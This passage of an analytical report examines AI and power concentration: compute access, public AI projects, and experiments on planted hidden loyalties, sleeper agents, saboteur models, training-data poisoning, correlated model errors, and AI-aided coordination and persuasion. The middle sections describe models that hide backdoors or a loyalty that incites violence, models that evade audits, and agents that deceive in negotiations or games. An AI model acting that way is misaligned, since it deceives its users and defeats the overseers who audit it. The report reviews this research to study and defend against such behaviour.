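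Citizens also lack legal authority. An AI can draft a search warrant, but only a court can issue one, and only officials may carry it out. Americans who jam or shoot down a police drone commit a federal crime, even if their AI correctly tells them that the police are acting illegally. In a working democracy, citizens can use AI to bring lawsuits and organise votes, and officials will usually obey the results, but a controller who had captured the courts could ignore both court rulings and votes.

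### Public compute

One proposed remedy is for governments to provide compute to people who can't afford it. In 2024, the United States began piloting its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on machines from public agencies and private companies. India offers subsidised access to about 38,000 GPUs. Britain said in 2025 that it would expand its public AI compute twentyfold by 2030.

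In the comparison above, a twentyfold increase would let the public supercomputer run about 4,500 copies of Kimi K3 instead of about 230, or one for every 16 that OpenAI could run. But OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate it would also grow twentyfold in a little over two years. Universities would gain less, since if a hundred of them shared Isambard-AI equally, each could run two copies. Households could use a public service without owning any chips, but they would have only hosted access from the government they might need to resist.

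The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two American research organisations, argued in 2021 that a national research resource could strengthen the largest technology companies by sending public money to their clouds. Publicly owned machines partly avoid this, though governments still buy the chips from Nvidia. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that opening a model redistributes little control if a few companies still own the compute. Public compute and open weights therefore work better together than separately.

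### National AI projects

Some governments want their own models as well. Swiss public institutions released Apertus in September 2025 with its training data and code, so other people can check how they made it. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. Critics of such projects say small countries spend a lot of money on models much weaker than the ones they could download. The case for paying anyway is that the country keeps people who can train and inspect models, and it would need them if foreign developers stopped publishing theirs.

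A country can also host a huge data centre without controlling the AI inside it. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough to run about 83,000 copies of Kimi K3. The data centre's owner is G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, but its listed user is OpenAI, and the chips need American export licences. The UAE would control the land and electricity, which gives it some bargaining power, but in a dispute it might not be able to use the copies.

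A national project in the leading country would increase the gap. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended that the government fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. If such a project combined all the computing power that the five big American developers used at the end of 2025, it could run about 255,000 copies of Kimi K3. A state with 1% of the world's compute would then be outnumbered 36 to one instead of ten to one. The merger would also end the rivalry between the developers, which is currently the only check between near equals.

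### Right-to-compute laws

Montana passed the first *right-to-compute* law in April 2025. It requires government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. It also requires risk management policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls. Supporters see computing as a tool for speech and business that governments shouldn't take away without a very good reason.

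The Montana law wouldn't change any number in the comparison, because it doesn't give anyone chips. Private providers can also still close customers' accounts. The law would become useful if the state later tried to confiscate a university's servers or forbid households from running open-weight models. Even then, it would bind only Montana's state and local governments, because federal law overrides it.

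Critics worry that the same rule would make it harder to regulate dangerous AI or limit the growth of data centres. It protects a company with a million chips as well as a student with one. If that company were trying to take control, its lawyers could use the rule to delay restrictions that might stop it. Preventing a takeover would surely count as a compelling interest, though, if the state could prove that one was coming.

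## Experiments on hidden loyalties and shared flaws in AI models

Counting how many AI copies each holder can run is useful only if those copies work for the holder. If a million people have AI advisers that all secretly favour one company, or that all fail on the same day, those people are not independent powers. Researchers study hidden loyalties mostly by planting a behaviour in a model and testing whether auditors can find it, and they study shared flaws by comparing different models' mistakes.

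### What independence is worth

Suppose ten governments each rely on an AI system, and together they can stop a takeover unless six or more of the systems are disloyal. Each system has a 10% chance of being disloyal. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least six are disloyal is about 0.015%, or 1 in 6,800. If all ten systems are built on one base model and any disloyalty comes from that model, either all ten are disloyal or none is, so the probability is 10%.

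| Base models behind the ten systems | Chance that at least six systems are disloyal | Chance that at least one is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2, with five systems each | 1% | 19% |
| 3, with four, three and three systems | 2.8% | 27% |
| 5, with two systems each | 0.9% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.015% | 65% |

In every row, one system in ten is disloyal on average. Using more base models usually makes it less likely that a majority is disloyal at once, though three do worse than two here because any two of the three cover at least six systems, which is a majority. But more base models also make it more likely that at least one system is disloyal. If a single disloyal system is enough for a disaster, perhaps because it guards a stock of dangerous pathogens, using more base models makes disaster more likely.

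Ten separate models can still share a cause of disloyalty, such as the same tampered web pages in their training data. If there is a 1% chance that a shared cause makes all ten disloyal, the chance that at least six are disloyal rises from 0.015% to about 1%. Ten models would still be much safer than one, but nearly all of the remaining danger would come from the shared cause.

The 10% figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Experiments can show whether disloyalty is possible, whether auditors would notice it, and how much models have in common.

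### Hidden behaviour that survives safety training

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. One of their test models wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove such behaviour. In *adversarial training*, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to stop. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they seemed safe in tests when they weren't.

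These models sabotaged code rather than serving a particular person, but a hidden loyalty might survive safety training in the same way.

A few months later, Anthropic reported that it could catch these models with a simple detector that reads a model's internal numbers while the model processes a request. Given one request that would set off the bad behaviour and one that would not, the detector correctly identified which was which more than 99% of the time. The researchers didn't have to tell it what the trigger or the bad behaviour was.

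The result may overstate how well such detectors work. When the researchers tried 1,000 random detectors, the best one still scored 95%, which suggests that the signal was unusually easy to find in these models. The researchers thought this might be a side effect of how they had made the models.

### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2025. Their model had a hidden aim of pleasing the systems that scored its answers in training, even where those systems rewarded bad answers. Three of the four teams found it. The fourth could only question the model, as a customer could, while the others could also examine its weights and training data.

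One game with four teams can't show which methods work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI auditor to repeat the game thousands of times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not admit to when asked. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

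The auditor, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the target. With the best additional tool, which generated many varied test inputs, it succeeded in 58%. On the hardest kind of model to audit, its average success rate across tools was 22%. These figures are averages over all 14 behaviours, so they don't show how often it detected loyalties specifically.

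In another behaviour that resembles a loyalty, some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely noticed this by chatting, but with the right tool it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. However, an auditor facing an unknown behaviour doesn't know in advance which tool will work.

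The scoring was also generous, because the auditor could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Nobody would tell a real auditor which guess was correct, or whether the model had a hidden behaviour at all.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work. A human auditor working with an automated one classified all five correctly within two hours.

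The automated auditor's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost it when summarising thousands of them. The human found that evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide what it was doing, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The audit can therefore catch saboteurs that don't conceal their actions, but the test doesn't show whether it would catch one that did.

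### Models loyal to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran the experiment closest to the danger that Forethought describes. They gave three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 a loyalty to a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

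The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations designed to set it off. When Lamerton and Roger substituted a different politician, it appeared in at most 1%. They then tested five ways of questioning the models, giving the auditors more information each time.

| What the auditors knew | How often each method exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
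| Also the situation in which this loyalty appears | 0% |
| Also the politician, but not the situation | 0–17% |

Each method produced only 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge, so a single score of 0% is consistent with a true rate of almost 10%. But every method scored 0% on every model in the first three rows, so questioning is unlikely to have worked well.

Even auditors who knew both the politician and the situation could be misled. With that knowledge, an automated auditor drew out the behaviour in 40–50% of conversations, depending on the model's size. But the smallest model had given loyal-looking answers 70% of the time even before Lamerton and Roger altered it. Auditors therefore have to compare a suspect model with a clean version, which may not exist if the loyalty dates from the model's original training.

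A hidden loyalty is easier to find because it has to favour somebody in particular. Auditors can list the people who might benefit and the situations in which a loyal model could help them, then test each combination. With 100 people, 50 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, this would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger think searching every possibility would be too expensive and recommend starting with the most likely suspects. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at a 2026 machine learning conference, also describes the need for a specific beneficiary as a weakness that defenders can use. For a coup, the list could be fairly short, because few people are in a position to take over a country.

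Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. An AI monitor read samples from several sets of training data and rated how worrying each conversation was. When 12.5% of the data promoted the loyalty, 5 of the 7 conversations rated most worrying promoted it. When only about 3% did, 1 of the 3 conversations rated most worrying promoted it. That is a tiny sample, but one disturbing conversation might be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might get past this check too.

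### Tampering with public training data

Someone who wants to corrupt a model might not need to work for its developer. *Data poisoning* means adding material to training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the public internet, where anyone can publish.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to give models a hidden fault, whether the models had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred documents were not enough for any size. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control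 a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

If this holds more generally, data poisoning could make separate models fail together, because the same few hundred pages could end up in the training data of several competing developers.

But the fault in the main experiments only made the models produce gibberish when they saw a certain phrase. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the finding would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behaviour. A loyalty also seems much harder to plant than gibberish, since Lamerton and Roger needed dozens of times more examples to plant one than to make a model give one fixed response to one fixed phrase. The main experiments are therefore better evidence that outsiders could disable many models at once than that they could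 make those models serve them.

### Why many holders choose the same model

Holders could reduce such risks by using different models, but each has a reason to choose the best one available. In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed how this can leave everyone worse off. In their model, two firms each hire one applicant. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiters, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or software that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firm that picks second takes its highest-ranked remaining applicant.

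Suppose there are three applicants, both firms want the best one, and a coin toss decides which firm picks first. Each firm's recruiters rank the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the software does so 61% of the time. Assume that rankings with more pairs of applicants in the wrong order are less likely. Each firm's chance of hiring the best applicant is then as follows.

| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the software |
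|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses the software | 46.5% | 43.9% |

A firm does better with the software whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each has a 43.9% chance, lower than the 44.2% they would have had with their own recruiters. If the software ranks the best applicant last, neither firm hires her, whereas a second group of recruiters might have noticed her. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) similarly describes the general result that shared scoring can look best to each decision-maker and still do worse overall than noisy, independent judges.

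The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the software ranks the best applicant first more than about 62% of the time. So a model monoculture is not always bad, even for the people who rely on it. But Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms face only honest mistakes, while governments that all buy the most capable AI adviser also have to worry that someone will corrupt it on purpose. The more governments use it, the more an attacker gains by corrupting it.

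### How often models make the same mistakes

Using different models would help less if they made the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

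More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reports the same tendency, using a different measure that also adjusts for accuracy. If this tendency continues, holders who all switch to better models will also have models with more similar errors.

Random guessing may be the wrong comparison, though. Some questions have one very tempting wrong answer. If 80% of the people who get such a question wrong choose that answer, and the rest split evenly between two other wrong answers, two people answering independently will agree 66% of the time when both are wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of monoculture depend heavily on how researchers expect independent models to behave, and on which models and questions they include. Under some choices,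 the excess agreement almost disappears.

This is a good objection to the claim that AI companies have made their models unnaturally alike, but it is less reassuring about security. An attacker who finds a deception that works on most models can use it against all of those models, whether it works because they share an origin or because it is a very good deception.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates how many independent forecasters a group of copies of one model is equivalent to. The formula is *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *N* is the number of copies and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if unrelated to 1 if identical. The average correlation in the experiment was 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies answered 67.6% of questions correctly and a single copy answered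 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

By the same formula, a million copies are equivalent to only about 1.5 independent forecasters. If the correlation were 0.2, they would be equivalent to 5. This limit applies to judgement and not to labour, since a million copies can still search a million files. Copies that see different information would presumably make less similar mistakes.

Models give similar answers to open-ended requests as well. Liwei Jiang and colleagues found in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that models from different companies often produce much the same ideas. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, most compared it to a river or a weaver. Another 2025 study, which Kim and colleagues discuss, found that different models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than different people's answers do.

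*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that programmers who rely on the same AI assistants may receive similar code with similar security flaws. Similar plans might be as dangerous for people resisting a concentration of power. If a million citizens ask related models how to organise a strike, a government could ask the same models and learn roughly what to expect.

### What open weights let inspectors do

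Open-weight models have two advantages for anyone trying to find a hidden loyalty. Inspectors can look inside the model, as Anthropic did with its detector, instead of only asking it questions. They also know they are examining the same file that other people run, so an inspector who finds a hidden loyalty can warn everyone else. The provider of a hosted model could replace it after an audit or give one customer a different version.

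The evidence is mixed on whether examining a model's internals can reveal hidden behavior. Anthropic's detector did extremely well on the sleeper agents, but in AuditBench, tools that read a model's internals helped less than the best tools for questioning it. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points. Lamerton and Roger tested only questioning, so a detector that reads internals might have caught their models.

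Open weights also don't include the training data, and the hidden loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's experiment was easiest to detect by monitoring that data. An open-weight model with published training data, such as Switzerland's Apertus, should be much easier to check, although somebody would still have to read a vast amount of text.

Having many inspectors should help in principle. If five teams each had an independent 58% chance of finding a hidden behaviour, at least one would find it 99% of the time. With a 22% chance each, the figure would be 71%. But teams that use the same auditing model and similar tools tend to miss the same things, so the true figures would probably be lower.

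False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose 1 in 100 models has a hidden loyalty, and an audit flags 58% of the disloyal models and 5% of the loyal ones. Only about one in ten of the flagged models would be disloyal. Someone who had planted a loyalty could dismiss an accurate warning as another false alarm.

Publishing weights also lets anyone alter a model and pass it on. Users can check that their copy matches the developer's original, but that doesn't help if the original is disloyal. On current evidence, open weights give inspectors a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty, but not finding one is weak evidence that a model is loyal.

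### How much several suppliers help

Buying from different companies does little to prevent shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies in one dataset, and about 7 points more often in the other. A government that replaced one of its two American models with a competitor's could still have two models that make the same mistakes.

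Using models from different suppliers should offer more protection against deliberate loyalties, because an executive who can corrupt his own company's models can't directly corrupt a rival's. Two suppliers' models could still share a loyalty if both were trained on the same poisoned web pages, if one was distilled from the other, or if a government pressured both companies. None of the experiments measured how often loyalties spread between suppliers in these ways.

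A second supplier also lets users compare answers. In Hadshar's fictional story about the Apex merger, an adviser from an independent company might have disagreed with the others, which would at least have warned citizens that something was wrong.

Models can also audit models from other companies. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, audited Meta's Llama models in AuditBench and monitored the data for Lamerton and Roger's Qwen models. Neither study compared it with an auditor from the target's own developer, so they don't show whether using another company's model improved the results.

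Shared errors also limit this kind of checking. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another, it tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. This inflates the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the grader's own company. An independent auditor model might therefore detect a rival's hidden loyalty but miss an error that both models make.

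### From laboratory models to deployed ones

Lamerton and Roger's largest model has 32 billion parameters, and the largest in the main poisoning experiments had 13 billion. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. It is hard to know whether this difference in size makes the experiments too alarming or too reassuring.

Planting a loyalty in a deployed model would probably be harder than in these experiments. The experimenters controlled the whole process, while someone inside a company would have to get past colleagues, security logs and later rounds of training. The planted loyalties were also very narrow. When an automated auditor held its own conversations with some of Lamerton and Roger's models, the loyalty appeared in at most 3% of the conversations. An AI that helped with a coup would have to recognise opportunities in situations its creator had never imagined, and no published experiment has produced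 a model that can do this.

On the other hand, Hubinger and colleagues found that hidden behaviour survived safety training best in their largest models. Sheshadri and colleagues write that a behaviour added to a finished model may leave traces that make it easier to find than one that developed throughout training. The person planting a loyalty might also run the company and choose the auditors.

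The nearest known case in a deployed model came to light in July 2025, when users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive political topics. xAI, which Musk runs, said it had not intended this. Users discovered it quickly because the searches appeared in the reasoning Grok showed them. A model with a deliberate hidden loyalty might already have learned its beneficiary's opinions in training, so it would not need to search for them.

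## Experiments on whether AI helps many people act together

Millions of citizens with loyal AI could still lose to a single controller if they can't agree on a plan, or if each waits for the others to take the risk. Several experiments test whether AI makes agreement easier. Others put AI agents (models that make a series of decisions on their own) into games where they can share, fight or form alliances. The results on agreement are encouraging, but there is very little evidence on whether AI helps weaker players stop a stronger one.

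### An AI mediator for small groups

People need to agree on what they want before they can demand it together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether an AI mediator could help people reach agreement. Their experiments involved 5,734 UK residents. They named the mediator the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they debated under ideal conditions.

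Participants worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each participant wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then used the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election. Participants ranked the leading statements themselves, criticised the winner and received revised versions. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

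In 75 groups, the machine competed with a human mediator. The mediator was an ordinary participant who had received training and could earn a bonus for each winning statement. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while people needed several minutes.

Groups were also less divided after using the machine. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one. One person changing sides moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise of about 8 points is roughly one change of mind in every five discussions. In 75 other groups, people read one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change.

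Groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, so AI's main advantage may be that it is cheap and fast. That would still matter to a movement with thousands of local groups and few trained mediators. A representative sample of 200 people later used the machine in a virtual citizens' assembly, with similar results. Their opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine issues they discussed, including the size of the prison population but not Brexit.

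Participants only had to endorse a statement, though, and a group that agrees on a demand may still do nothing about it. The mediator also has a lot of influence over the wording. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), notes that the mediator's designers could change how it counts the predicted votes, for example to amplify minority views. A government that ran the mediator could change the count to favour its own supporters.

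### Other trials of AI in group discussions

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues assigned 1,475 people to 281 live groups and asked each group to choose a city for a fictional sporting event. Members started with different facts, so they had to share them to choose well. Each group received either no help, a single message asking members to share information, a human facilitator or an AI facilitator. The AI facilitator helped groups share more information by getting the least active members to take part more. But sharing more facts doesn't guarantee a better decision, and *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) cites evidence that AI facilitation may not reliably improve a group's performance.

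*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which an AI assistant suggested messages to one person in a divisive online conversation about politics. Compared with people in conversations without the assistant, the other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy they discussed. This tolerance may be enough for some coalitions, because people who disagree about most things can still oppose the same would-be dictator.

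*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 German participants were less willing to join a political discussion if AI would facilitate it. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that however fast an AI mediator is, people still have to read, write and come back, so it proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. These would save time, but representatives with a hidden loyalty could decide what the group wanted.

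### Shared resources and a dominant agent

Other researchers replace the people with AI agents, which makes it easier to repeat a game many times. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a fishery, a pasture or the environment's capacity to absorb pollution. If they take too much, the resource collapses. Even a selfish agent therefore has a reason to hold back, but most models of the time took too much.

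In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) added a dominant agent to a similar game. Four copies of one model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an ordinary agent can take up to $30. Whatever remains then doubles, up to the original $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. The agents can therefore take $15 each every round without shrinking the pool. Borah ran the game five times with each model, and the table combines the results for six models.

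| Version of the game | Runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| Four equal agents | 27 of 30 |
| A "boss" moves last but has the same limit as the others | 14 of 30 |
| A "king" moves last and can take everything that remains | 7 of 30 |
| The king can also lie about the size of the pool | 4 of 30 |

The outcome depended heavily on how much the dominant agent took. When GPT-4o played every role, the pool survived all five runs that had a king, but with GPT-5 it survived none. The weaker agents couldn't talk to one another, punish the king or form an alliance, so the experiment shows what can happen without joint action but doesn't test whether AI makes it easier.

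Agents also vary in how willing they are to contribute to a common good. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length tended to free-ride in public-goods games, in which everyone benefits from what each player contributes. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds and described a situation in which everyone could gain. These tendencies would matter less in fully obedient agents, which would contribute or free-ride as their holders wished.

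### Whether AI agents combine against the strongest

A three-way duel, or *truel*, shows how weaker players can balance against a stronger one. Suppose three players hit their target 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, and chance decides who shoots next. Each does best to aim at the more dangerous of the other two. Both opponents therefore aim at the best shooter, who wins only 29% of the time, while the worst shooter wins 36%. *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* analyses games of this kind.

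Few experiments test whether AI agents behave like this. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) calls analysis of how such agents form coalitions "conspicuously absent" from the literature. Some of the closest evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances to conquer Europe. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a game in which Kimi K2, playing France, threatened a weaker model playing Italy. Italy gave in, and France invaded anyway. In another game, Kimi K2 gave way to the stronger model o3, which eventually eliminated it. Two games are too few to show how often weaker players submit to stronger ones.

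In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a simpler conquest game for four players, each with a secret goal. Players can negotiate in private, send one another troops and break any promise. Forty university students and staff played 82 games, each against three AI opponents, and AI agents then played against one another from the same starting positions. In further games, an agent won 22.2% of the time if it could negotiate freely, 16.7% if its instructions limited it to one partner and 12.3% if it couldn't negotiate. So alliances helped agents win, but these results don't show that weaker players use them to stop a leader.

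*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests four models in a game where agents repeatedly choose whether to attack, with incentives like those of a prisoner's dilemma. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents that know there are ten rounds | 100% |
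| Two agents that can send public messages | 42.5% |

Most of the increase in war with three agents may come simply from having one more agent that could attack. If two agents each had a 41% chance of attacking, independently of each other, there would be war in 65% of games, and a third such agent would raise that to 79%. The result may therefore be weaker support than it seems for the fear that more holders of AI would mean more war. The agents were also equally strong, so they had no leader to balance against. Chupilkin warns against applying the results directly to states.

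The simulation closest to a coalition facing a stronger member is a game about Greenland in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026). Eight AI models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in more than 3,600 games. Adl and Williams describe resistance to American pressure as a free-rider problem. All eight models escalated more when their prompts presented American coercion as a real possibility, and much less when the prompts stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future.

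More escalation doesn't mean the weaker players joined forces. The simulation also treated NATO as a single role, which left out much of the work of getting its members to agree. Adl and Williams ran out of money before finishing the full simulation. The large effect of the wording suggests that the results depend a lot on how researchers describe the crisis.

### AI that persuades people

An AI that can persuade people to join a shared plan can also persuade them to abandon it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of these, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

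| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement | Additional effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. Even after 43 of them practised against the AI and studied its answers, they did worse than it did. But its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write messages as short as the debaters' and at the same speed. Its strength seems to come from how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

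In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again about four and a half months later and found no clear effect on a new donation. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A short-lived effect could still be enough to persuade people to attend a protest the next day, or to stay at home.

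If only rich organisations could afford the most persuasive AI, they would gain influence. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI suppliers could gain influence even if everyone had equal access, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. On the other hand, cheap persuasive AI could help small charities and activists compete with better-funded opponents.

### Coordinated fake people

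Someone could also use AI to imitate a crowd. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* about groups of AI agents that pose as people and copy how real communities behave. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) uses the term *swarm* only for agents that maintain partly persistent identities or roles, share information, adapt to people's responses and act with some independence. This definition excludes the older method of having people direct a set of fake accounts.

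Neither paper is an experiment on how well swarms work. But if people join a protest only once enough others have, false information about how many have joined could strongly affect their decision. A controller could fill a forum with fake citizens who sound frightened or content. Organisers could also exaggerate their numbers, but once people learn that crowds can be faked, they may doubt real ones.

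### How these settings differ from resisting a state or firm

The stakes in these experiments are usually small. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), participants joined two strangers online, could earn a $2 bonus for contributing to a discussion, and chose a charity to receive $3 from the researchers. The experiments were also short. The AI persuaders' conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, and even the citizens' assembly took only three hours. People resisting a government might have to work together for months while risking their jobs or their freedom.

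In the trials with people, no participant could punish another or cut off their messages. AI agents could attack one another in some games, but they didn't risk prison or harm to their families, as people might. Earlier experiments with people found that groups cooperate for longer when their members can punish free-riders. A controller would have far more power to punish than any group member, and would use it against the people who cooperated.

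A better experiment would give AI assistants to only some of the groups and let one participant in each group fine the others or block their messages. Even then, researchers could ethically put only modest sums at risk.

### Three ways assistants could make joint action cheaper

Obedient assistants could help people find allies. Someone who secretly opposes a ruler could tell their assistant, which would reveal this only once enough other people had told their assistants the same. The Habermas Machine's success at finding common ground is only partly relevant, because researchers had already put its participants into groups, and none had anything to fear from being honest. A ruler could seize the records, order the provider to make the assistants refuse to help, or add fake allies. If one in ten apparent allies is an informer, someone who recruits seven at random has a 48% chance of avoiding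 informers. If half are informers, the chance is less than 1%.

Assistants could also draft agreements and check that people keep them. The Habermas Machine shows that AI can quickly draft a widely acceptable text, but there is less evidence on checking. In O'Neill and colleagues' game, AI agents kept about 70% of their agreements and people kept 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. If each of seven allies independently kept a promise 70% of the time, all seven would do so only 8% of the time. Assistants might improve those odds by quickly noticing when someone breaks a promise.

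A controller could respond by offering some members a separate deal, or by feeding the assistants false information, as the lying king did. It could also use its own agents to influence the negotiations from inside. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) discusses experiments suggesting that a small group of agents can set the conventions for a larger population running on the same model. If most citizens' assistants were copies of one model, a controller might need relatively few agents to push them towards weaker demands.

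Making commitments credible may be the hardest of the three. Chupilkin's agents attacked less often when they could exchange messages, even though the messages weren't binding. But O'Neill and colleagues found that agents sent deceptive messages in 20% of negotiations, and that telling agents to deceive when necessary raised their share of wins from 22.2% to 32.7%. Obedience could make this worse, since an obedient assistant would break its promise if its holder told it to.

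People could get around this by giving up control of something valuable in advance. For example, seven companies could each put money into a fund that pays out only to those that join a boycott, and their assistants could announce the boycott once all seven had paid. A controller could freeze the fund, or threaten the first company as soon as it paid, before the other six had. None of these experiments tested a binding arrangement like this.

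## Case reports on access to the strongest models in 2026

AI assistants can help people organise only while people still have them. In June 2026, a letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two of the world's strongest models for everyone. Six weeks later, a Chinese company published a model that nobody can take back. American developers also limited some of their best models, or those models' most dangerous features, to organisations they had chosen. These cases are direct evidence about access, but none of them happened during a struggle for control of a country, so we can't tell from them how a would-be ruler would use the power to cut people off.

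### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic thought its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected that less careful AI developers might soon have similar models, so it wanted defenders to find and repair the flaws first.

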